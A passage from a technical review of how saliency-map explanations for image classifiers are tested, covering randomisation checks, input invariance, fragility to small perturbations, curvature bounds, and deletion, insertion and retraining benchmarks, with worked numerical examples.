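These arguments are convincing when the network is only partly randomised. They do not justify a map that persists after every layer's weights have been randomised, as the guided backpropagation map of the X-ray did. The objection to SSIM casts doubt on the gradient's good score but not on guided backpropagation's bad one. Binder and colleagues also concede that blurring creates unnatural images, so the tests that favour guided backpropagation are imperfect too.

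Binder and colleagues accept that destroying what the network has learned should change the saliency map, but they would use the test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version of their paper, they wrote more mildly that such tests "can be overinterpreted".

### Revised tests and their own problems

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. They began by comparing the two orders of scrambling on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, ImageNet accuracy fell to chance after one layer was scrambled. But when scrambling started at the input layer, the maps changed faster and the methods differed less. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by scrambling from the output layer, now looked much more dependent on the weights.

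Their "smooth" test scrambles the network from the bottom and, like SmoothGrad, averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them. This made the gradient methods look considerably worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

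The "efficient" test avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The result is the relative increase after complete scrambling:

(ξ(scrambled) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original).

If 90% of the scores were in one bin and 10% in another, ξ would be 0.33. If scrambling spread them evenly over four bins, ξ would rise to 1.39, giving a result of about 3.3. A method that always returned noise would show no increase, because its entropy would already be high before scrambling. The test assumes that a faithful map of an untrained network is more disorderly than one of a trained network, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

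This test ranked guided backpropagation above the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. Hedström and colleagues also included random scores as a control, which should always have ranked last. In some settings, however, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or basic LRP ranked below them by small margins.

They also measured how reliable the tests themselves are. A reliable test should give nearly the same results after a tiny disturbance to the image or network, and clearly different ones after a severe disturbance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods. In every combination, at least one revised test scored higher, but sometimes by as little as 0.001, and no revised test scored above 0.74.

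Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some extent under scrambling and so passed the yes-or-no version of the test. This makes Binder and colleagues' advice hard to apply. The yes-or-no test excludes almost nothing unless it requires a minimum amount of change, and any minimum depends on the similarity measures they criticised.

### A method built to pass

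Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, modified gradient times input so that classes compete for pixels. The method computes a map for every class. In the map for the chosen class, it keeps a pixel's positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other scores to zero. For example, if a pixel scores 0.4 for "3" and 0.6 for "7", the method sets its score to zero in the map for "3".

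When the gradients are random, each of the k classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so the chosen class keeps about 1/k of the pixels, or one in a thousand for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Gupta and Arora found that in a well-trained network the predicted class's logit was often two to four times as large as the others. The sum of a class's pixel scores is roughly proportional to its logit, so the predicted class wins enough pixels for its map to stay recognisable.

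The method behaved as intended. On VGG-19, its map went almost blank when any one layer was randomised, while the ordinary gradient-times-input map still showed the bird. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps of a scrambled VGG-16. For an AlexNet trained on shuffled MNIST labels, it removed the outline of the digit.

The blank maps show that the method depends on the weights, but they don't show that the network relied on the pixels the method keeps. Gupta and Arora compared the maps for trained networks with gradient times input maps by eye, and found them similar in quality. Competition may also discard useful evidence. For example, a wheel could contribute a lot to the "car" score and still disappear from the "car" map because it scored slightly higher for "truck".

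In an extreme case, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the resulting noise as a map. The noise would change completely with the weights, so the program would pass both tests, but its maps would explain nothing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes the weight test as a necessary condition. The raw gradient also passes the weight test, although it gives zero to the only input that matters in the saturation example.

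Failing a randomisation test counts against a method only if scrambling the network changed which pixels mattered to the output. It mostly did not in the ResNet-34, and on MNIST the digit's pixels could be the ones that mattered both before and after. Gupta and Arora suggest looking for tests that disrupt the network less.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

The tests have become a routine part of work on saliency maps. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to give the result of at least one. They say a method largely insensitive to the weights should not, on its own, support strong claims about how a particular model reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the label test as a measure of fidelity and notes that researchers can shuffle all the labels or only some.

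Many papers use the weight test to support a new network or method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading version to a transformer that produces its own saliency maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used the test to check Grad-CAM maps of a small CNN that recognises hand signs, and combined it with tests that remove or restore the highlighted pixels. This combination is sensible because a map that depends on the weights could still highlight the background behind the signer.

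The weaknesses in measuring similarity persist. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. Choosing layers at random avoids always starting from the top. But two unrelated patterns of noise would get nearly the maximum score, and a map whose signs had all reversed would count as unchanged.

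*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports results that depend heavily on the measure used. After complete scrambling, the transformer's own map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change, but the highest-scoring tenth of the patches before and after overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the scores (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rank three patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

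Shortcuts still complicate the randomisation test outside image classification. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains a weather model that passes the weather from six hours earlier directly to its output. Part of the forecast therefore does not depend on the scrambled weights, and *GNN-VIEW* had to adapt the test. It applied the adapted test to a hurricane, to 50 randomly chosen forecast targets and to the 50 targets with the largest errors, and added a deletion test.

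*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the comparison with an untrained network to sparse autoencoders for language models. Automatic scores of how interpretable the autoencoders' features were could be surprisingly similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights.

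## Stability under changes that leave the prediction alone

A randomisation test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether the saliency map changes. Researchers have also done the reverse, changing something that does not affect the prediction and checking whether the map stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose input invariance, the requirement that a map should respond to a change in the input only as much as the network does. If the network fully cancels the change, the map should stay the same.

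### Moving the zero point

Kindermans and colleagues add the same fixed image m to every input. A network can cancel this shift through its biases, the constants that its first layer adds to the weighted sums. If a unit computes w · x + b, changing its bias to b − w · m gives

w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b.

All later activations and the output then stay the same too. So does the gradient, because it depends on the weights and on which ReLUs are active, and neither has changed. Here is the calculation for a single weight of 2, an input of 1 and a shift of −1:

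```
                        before   after
input                      1       0
bias                       0       2
output                     2       2
gradient                   2       2
gradient times input       2       0
```

Gradient times input attributes the whole output to the input before the shift and none of it afterwards, although the output is still 2.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on MNIST with a network of three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and no convolutions. The original network took images with black as 0 and white as 1, and a copy with adjusted biases took images with black as −1 and white as 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. In another test, the fixed image was a checkerboard.

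| Method | Baseline | Shift of −1 everywhere | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, guided backpropagation | none | same map | not tested |
| Gradient times input | zero (built in) | different map | different map |
| Integrated gradients | zero | different map | different map |
| Integrated gradients | darkest value in the data | same map | different map |
| LRP | zero (built in) | different map | different map |
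| PatternAttribution | estimated from the data | same map | same map |

The raw gradient would also pass the checkerboard test, since the derivation holds for any fixed image. PatternAttribution passes because it estimates its baseline from how the inputs vary together with a unit's output, and adding a constant does not change how they vary. SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method whose maps it averages.

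Kindermans and colleagues also used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, faint enough to leave the digit visible. The network classified the digit as before, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients showed a cat.

#### Does zero mean anything?

One objection is that these maps should change, because a baseline of zero is a black picture in the original images and a white one in the shifted images. The two maps therefore explain the output relative to different pictures.

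Temperature has the same problem. Suppose an ice-cream stall sells 2 × (degrees Celsius) + 100 cones a day. At 20 °C, the temperature "contributes" 40 cones. In kelvins, the same rule is 2 × (kelvins) − 446, and the same temperature contributes 586. Both figures are correct, but neither means much without another day to compare with. The slope is 2 cones per degree on both scales.

Sarpong and Commey take this view of attribution in general. They hold that every additive method needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one, and that all methods make such assumptions.

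The objection works well for integrated gradients. If the baseline shifts together with the photographs, the difference between them stays the same, and so do the gradients along the path. The map is therefore unchanged under any fixed shift, including the checkerboard. The failures in the table come from keeping the baseline's values the same after the shift, when those values represent a different image.

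It works less well for gradient times input and LRP, because their users never choose a baseline. Many programs subtract the average image from a photograph before passing it to the network, so a value of zero represents a dull grey. Gradient times input then gives no credit to pixels of that grey, regardless of how the network uses them. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to remove the shift, but they acknowledge that this would not cover every transformation a network might cancel.

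Passing the test is weak evidence for a method. An edge detector that subtracts neighbouring pixels also passes, because a shift of −1 at every pixel cancels out in the subtraction.

### Adding one function to every logit

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) consider adding the same function g(x) to all of a network's logits, another change that the softmax cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

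Suppose the "boat" logit is 2x and the "horse" logit is x, and we add −2x to both:

```
                                  original    −2x added
"boat" logit                         2x           0
"horse" logit                         x          -x
gradient of "boat" logit              2           0
gradient of "horse" logit             1          -1
"boat" minus "horse"                  x           x
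probability of "boat" at x = 1      0.73        0.73
```

The original and altered networks output the same probabilities, but a map of the "boat" logit gives x a score of 2 in the original and 0 in the altered one. When x increases, the "boat" logit rises in the original network, while only the "horse" logit falls in the altered one, so the probabilities do not distinguish evidence for a boat from evidence against a horse. This weakens Simonyan and colleagues' reason for using logits, which was that a probability can rise merely because another class's score falls.

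The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favour one set of logits over another that gives the same probabilities. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same probabilities near an image but very different logit maps. They show that this is possible, but do not measure how often it happens.

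#### Using probabilities instead

The natural reply is to differentiate something that the added function cannot affect. The difference between the two logits has a gradient of 1 in both networks. The gradient of a probability is safe as well, because it is built from such differences. With y for the probabilities and z for the logits,

∂y_c/∂x = y_c · Σ_i y_i · (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_i/∂x).

At x = 1 this gives 0.20 for "boat" in both networks.

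A map of a logit difference requires choosing a rival class, and "boat rather than horse" may depend on different pixels from "boat rather than aeroplane". The gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is confident. At x = 10, the probability of "boat" is 0.99995 and its gradient is 0.00005. Rescaling would make the map visible again, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when the true values are this small, noise left over from training can easily dominate them.

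Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, especially for integrated gradients, whose path usually includes images on which the network is less confident. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the opposite in practice. Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities, and integration methods with logits. It also notes that current methods generally fail to distinguish clearly between the two.

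#### Why logit maps look sensible anyway

The gradients of the logits often highlight the object, which is odd if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also contain a rough model of what images of each class look like. A logit map would then show which changes make the image more typical of its class, and these may differ from the changes that distinguish that class from the others.

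They tested this with four versions of an 18-layer residual network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. One was an ordinary network, one had an additional loss that improved its implicit model of images, one had a loss that made that model worse, and one had a simple penalty on large gradients. They synthesised images from each network by raising a class's logit, then used a separately trained classifier to identify the class. The classifier was right for 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% with the improved model, 16% with the worsened one and 80% with the gradient penalty.

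The networks with better images also had better saliency maps, judged by how little accuracy fell when Srinivas and Fleuret deleted the lowest-scoring pixels. Their maps were even better at identifying unimportant pixels for the ordinary network than that network's own maps. This is a problem for reading a logit map as a description of one particular classifier. But the gradient penalty worked as well as the loss designed to improve the image model, so smoothness may explain the results as well as a better image model does.

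The argument also applies to activation maximisation, because adding a function to every logit changes which image maximises a logit. After adding −2x in the example, the "boat" logit is 0 for every x, so the search has no gradient to follow.

Switching to probabilities does not remove every difficulty. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid oscillation, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 1. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) also demonstrates, using a VGG-19, that someone can alter a network to produce misleading maps without changing its predictions.

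### Small changes to the photograph

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, classified correctly. Each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a change this small is hard to see. They tested the raw gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, comparing the maps before and after the alteration by rank correlation and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

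Randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8 reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods, although the predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. However, the drop in overlap exaggerates what a viewer would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes mostly affected small areas and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

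Changes designed to disturb the map had much larger effects. Some moved its centre far across the photograph, and others concentrated the high scores in a chosen place. The map for one photograph, which the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, shifted to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb. The maps of small CIFAR-10 images were more stable than those of ImageNet photographs.

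Class scores can change even when the predicted label does not. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, therefore kept the network's whole output nearly constant. They altered a photograph almost invisibly until its map resembled that of another photograph. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. This worked for six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP, on 100 images each with VGG-16. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. They got comparable results with three other CNNs.

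### The curvature account

A gradient-based saliency map can change while the output stays constant because the map depends on the output's gradient rather than its value. If the output is the height of a hill, the gradient points straight uphill. Someone who walks around a round hill along a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction keeps turning. Walking one metre turns it by about 6 degrees on a contour with a radius of 10 metres, and by about 57 degrees on one with a radius of 1 metre.

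The images that give a network the same output form a contour of this kind in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for two images p and q on it,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ_max · d(p, q),

where n is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, λ_max is the largest curvature nearby, and d is the distance along the contour. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so a tight bend allows a large change in the map over a short distance.

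The proof requires a smoothed ReLU. With an ordinary ReLU, the contour consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the gradient jumps no matter how short the step is. With a smoothed ReLU, the curvature is at most βC, where β measures how sharply the smoothed ReLU bends and C depends on the weights.

Ghorbani and colleagues describe the same effect using the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives, whose entries measure how each pixel's gradient changes when any pixel changes. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ. They argue that the effect is worse for large images because many tiny changes add up. In a model S = g(w · x), the gradient changes in proportion to w · δ. If w has length 1 and n equal weights, changing each pixel by ε in the worst direction makes w · δ equal to √n · ε, which is 10ε for 100 pixels and 100ε for 10,000.

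This model doesn't explain how a disturbance could move a saliency map. Its gradient is always a multiple of w, so a disturbance only makes the whole map stronger or weaker, and Ghorbani and colleagues remove that change by rescaling their maps before comparing them. A map can move only if the network has several units whose influence changes by different amounts. The CIFAR-10 result fits the argument about image size, but the experiments on the two datasets also used different networks.

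Reducing the curvature gives better evidence for the curvature account. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with smoothed versions, only while computing the map, and largely recovered the maps that manipulated photographs had before the manipulation. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed many more passes through the network. Maps computed with the smoothed ReLUs were also harder to manipulate directly, though this was still possible. Like SmoothGrad maps, they describe a smoothed version of the network.

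Later work relies on the same link. According to *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), maps stay nearly constant under small disturbances if training keeps the Hessian small, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the size of the Hessian to bound the largest curvature. Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for integrated gradients that depends on both slope and curvature. Even without curvature, these attributions change slightly when a pixel changes, because the method multiplies the slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still calls fragility a common problem of attribution methods, and offers maps guaranteed not to change under disturbances below a certain size.

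### Has the network's reasoning changed?

A changed map may accurately reflect a change in the network's response. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves say that the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at both images and that the fragility lies in the network. This argument is strongest for the raw gradient, which is meant to measure only sensitivity.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) extend this reply in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time in a task with two classes. To avoid relying on attribution methods, they built a classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. It selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, then classifies the sentence from those words alone.

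They then replaced up to 10% of the words with close substitutes, searching for the replacements that most changed the selected words without changing the prediction. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found replacements that made the classifier select none of the same words. This rose to 50.5% when they replaced up to 20% of the words. A good explanation of these predictions would have to change. But replacing a word is a bigger change than invisibly disturbing a photograph, and Dombrowski and colleagues kept the outputs much closer to constant than they needed to just to preserve the label.

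Measuring the network's internal response would help to show whether the network or the explanation method caused a map to change. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, in a hidden layer's activations or, in a slightly different form, in the logits. Suppose a 1% change in the input changes a map by 50%, so the ratio for the input is 50. If the activations changed by 40%, the ratio for the hidden layer is only 1.25, and the network's own response could account for the new map. If the activations changed by only 2%, the hidden-layer ratio is 25, and the method is a more likely cause.

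Agarwal and colleagues applied these measures to tables of credit, bail and income records, not to images. No method was completely stable, and SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to activations and logits. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes the measures as a response to an older measure that considered only the input and assumed that a network behaves similarly on similar inputs. All of these ratios would be zero, a perfect score, for a method that always returned the same map, so they are useful only alongside a test of whether the map depends on the network.

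Even if the network causes the instability, the map may be unsuitable for its purpose. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical and get the same diagnosis, their maps could still direct the doctor to different tissue. Knowing that both maps show the gradient correctly would not help the doctor choose between them.

### Stability of the network or of the pair?

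Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that choosing a particular network is not enough to get reliable maps, because stability also depends on the saliency method. They trained three CNNs to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which training also adjusts the deeper layers. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

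The maps come from two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps using higher-order gradients. The table gives the area that both the earlier and the later map highlight, as a fraction of the area that at least one of them highlights.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
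| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both, so stability also depends on the network. The experiment measures a different kind of stability from the tests on disturbed photographs. Fine-tuning changed the weights and improved the networks, so some change in the maps was to be expected, even on images whose labels stayed the same.

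Two closely related methods provide only limited support for a general claim, but the work on small disturbances is consistent with it. Ghorbani and colleagues found that integrated gradients were more stable than the raw gradient on the same network, while Dombrowski and colleagues derived a bound that relates the gradient's stability to the network's curvature.

Elangovan and Ting partly agree with the objection that different methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree, but reply that this is why a result from one method cannot establish stability in general. They compare an unqualified claim of stability to a claim of statistical significance that does not name the test. They want medical device manufacturers to name the attribution method when they apply for approval, and to revalidate the device if they change the method.

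## Whether saliency maps mark the right pixels and help people

A saliency map can depend on the network's weights and stay stable, yet still mark the wrong pixels. This is hard to check because, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew the right pixels would not need the map. Researchers have therefore compared maps with object outlines, deleted the highlighted pixels, planted cues whose influence they knew, and measured whether the maps help people with a task.

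### Object outlines as a substitute

When the correct pixels aren't known, the easiest way to check a saliency map is to compare it with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. The "pointing game" counts how often the map's brightest point falls inside this region, and other measures calculate how much the map and the region overlap. All of these measures assume that the network relies on the object, but the boat classifier relied on the water instead.

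Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, with a CNN that identifies brain tumours with 97.90% accuracy. They scored each map by dividing the share of its brightness inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. Two kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, covered similar areas (3.86% and 4.66% of the image), but the median scores for the group's own method were 1.73 and 4.20. Unlike meningiomas, which have sharp edges, gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the outline, which the network may use as evidence. If so, a faithful map would get a low score. They did not test this explanation, and the outlines cannot show whether the maps were faithful or wrong.

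A method can also locate tumours better than others even though its maps hardly depend on how the network classifies the scan. Among the eight existing methods in their comparison, LayerCAM did best in the pointing game, with its brightest point inside the tumour in 30.73% of scans. But when they randomised only the classifier head, the final part of the network, the new LayerCAM maps had a correlation of 0.920 with the originals.

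Map resolution also affects the scores. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, less than one cell of the 8×8 grid that Grad-CAM used. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans, about as often as a random point would. A diffuse map covers more of a large box than a concentrated one does. On ordinary photographs, where the objects filled 44.4% of the image on average, Grad-CAM++ overlapped the boxes more than the new method did (42.75% against 26.10%), but its brightest point landed on the object less often (88.22% against 94.72%).

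### Deleting and restoring pixels

Pixel deletion tests the map on the network itself. A program removes the highest-scoring pixels first, usually by making them black, grey or blurred, and records how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Here are invented results for an image cut into four patches:

```
patches changed              0     1     2     3     4     area
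deletion, map's order       0.9   0.5   0.2   0.1   0.1    0.325
deletion, random order      0.9   0.8   0.6   0.3   0.1    0.550
insertion, map's order      0.1   0.4   0.7   0.8   0.9    0.600
insertion, random order     0.1   0.2   0.5   0.8   0.9    0.500
```

The last column is the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. A good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion, so this map beats the random order on both.

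Deletion tests whether the network needs the highlighted pixels, while insertion tests whether they are enough. The two tests can give different results. If a network can recognise a cat from either eye, restoring one eye to a blank image raises the score, but deleting one eye from the photograph doesn't change it.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, got a split result of this kind from a small CNN that identifies crop diseases with 99.52% accuracy. They tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images. The deletion areas were 0.356 and 0.340, against 0.225 for a random order, so deleting the highlighted pixels damaged the prediction less than deleting pixels at random. The maps did slightly better than a random order on insertion, with areas of 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

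Mandal and colleagues explain this result by saying that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so plenty of evidence remains after a compact region is deleted. Another possibility is that random deletion affects the network like noise, because it scatters small changes across the leaf. In a separate experiment, the strongest added noise cut the network's accuracy from 99.57% to 20.16%, while accuracy stayed above 90% under all but the strongest blur. The random order may have done better because it produced stranger images. Mandal and colleagues consider insertion more informative for pictures like these, and insertion also favours their maps.

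Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a similar conflict between insertion and deletion on brain scans. The more detailed version of their method had the best insertion area, 0.847, but its deletion area of 0.510 was worse than Grad-CAM's 0.465. They also blame scattered pixels, but for the opposite effect. They think removing scattered pixels damages a scan less than removing one solid patch. They trust deletion less on scans because the training data contains nothing that looks like missing tissue, but insertion also shows the network incomplete scans.

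Some newer methods use the test score to build the map. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves a search that divides an image into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the region that raises the class score most. The basic search runs the network about 4,000 times per image. Starting from a well-chosen group of regions raised the insertion area for ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848 on correctly classified images, but the deletion area worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. A high insertion score is not independent evidence for a method that searches for it, but it does show that the chosen regions are enough to restore the prediction when a particular filler covers the rest.

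#### Which question does the score answer?

Deletion and insertion usually follow the score of a single class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps are for, and that users often want a comparison, such as why a network chose "husky" over another breed. Suppose a network gives "husky" a probability of 0.6 and "malamute" 0.3:

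```
what is deleted     "husky"   "malamute"   "malamute" minus "husky"
nothing               0.6        0.3              -0.3
the eyes              0.2        0.6               0.4
the whole dog         0.1        0.1               0.0
```

A map of the whole dog scores highest under ordinary deletion, because deleting the dog lowers the "husky" score most. A map of the eyes better explains the choice between the two classes, because deleting the eyes reverses the decision. One of the four measures that Elisha and colleagues propose uses the difference between the two classes' scores, averaged over nine levels of deletion, though it still relies on damaged images.

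### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues measured how much of a deletion result arises because the network was not trained on damaged images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the photographs, but the original network had not been trained to use it in that form.

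Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks from scratch on the damaged images. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. A method scores better the further the new network's accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of saliency methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each condition. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector.

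Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, to show why retraining matters. They deliberately ranked the inputs in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed inputs, so the useless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

On the photographs, the raw gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion at every level, and no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Two pixels and two noisy copies show how the rankings can differ:

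```
           copy 1   copy 2   average   average square   variance
pixel A       3       -3        0            9              9
pixel B       1        1        1            1              0
```

SmoothGrad ranks B above A, the reverse of the other two. Squaring a single map, without noisy copies, gave results only slightly better than random, so losing the sign does not fully explain the improvement. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, but could not explain why.

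#### What ROAR can miss

The map explains the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its head, and the map correctly highlights the head. If the new network can learn to recognise the bird by its wings, accuracy will hardly fall and the faithful map will get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and use several levels of deletion partly to detect it. Deletion could also help the new network, because removing every pixel of a bird leaves a gap whose outline may reveal the species.

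Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they updated in 2026, show that ROAR favours blurry maps. They first deleted pixels from bird photographs without using any saliency method, either one by one at random or as a single random rectangle:

| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
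| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither ranking contains any information about a network, but the rectangle would get a much better ROAR score because it can hide a whole bird. When the removed pixels are scattered, a few remaining ones are enough to show what lies around them.

Song and colleagues then blurred finished saliency maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three datasets and nine kinds of map. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later test intended to reduce ROAR's biases. Some differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

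They also constructed a case in which maps get a better ROAR score by losing all information about the network. Each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. The original maps mark one pixel or the other, depending on the network. When a map marks the second pixel, deleting it leaves the label readable from the first. If a program changes every map to mark the first pixel, deleting the marked pixel always removes the information needed to determine the label, and the ROAR score improves. The changed maps show which pixel is useful for the task, regardless of which network they are supposed to explain.

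Two earlier tests on CIFAR-10 fit this account. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM ranked among the best methods, while integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying their mathematical requirements. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

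However, the preference for blurry maps does not easily explain why the raw gradient did worse than random pixels. Randomly scattered pixels form no large solid patches, so this bias should, if anything, have helped the gradient. Redundant evidence and revealing gaps remain possible explanations. The simplest possible explanation is that the pixels with the largest gradients do not carry most of the information.

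### Do the tests agree with one another?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated the tests like the questionnaires that psychologists check for consistency. They trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. They left out ROAR, which requires a lot of computing and can rate only a method as a whole, never a single map. Their main measure was the average fall in the class probability,

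(1/(L + 1)) · Σ (f(x₀) − f(x_k)), summed from k = 1 to L,

where x_k is the image after k deletions. In the four-patch example, the map's order gives (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.54 and the random order gives 0.36.

The results depended on details that researchers often choose without giving a reason. Gradient times input came first when deleted pixels took the average colour, but DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, came first when they took random colours. Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the ranking, so that the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. This test should also identify the best method, since a good map would keep the probability high for longest.

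Tomsett and colleagues trace part of the reversal to plain areas such as sky. An edge detector gives these areas low scores, and painting them in the average colour removes little information. Painting over an edge in the same colour does not erase it completely, because a line of uniform pixels still marks where the edge was.

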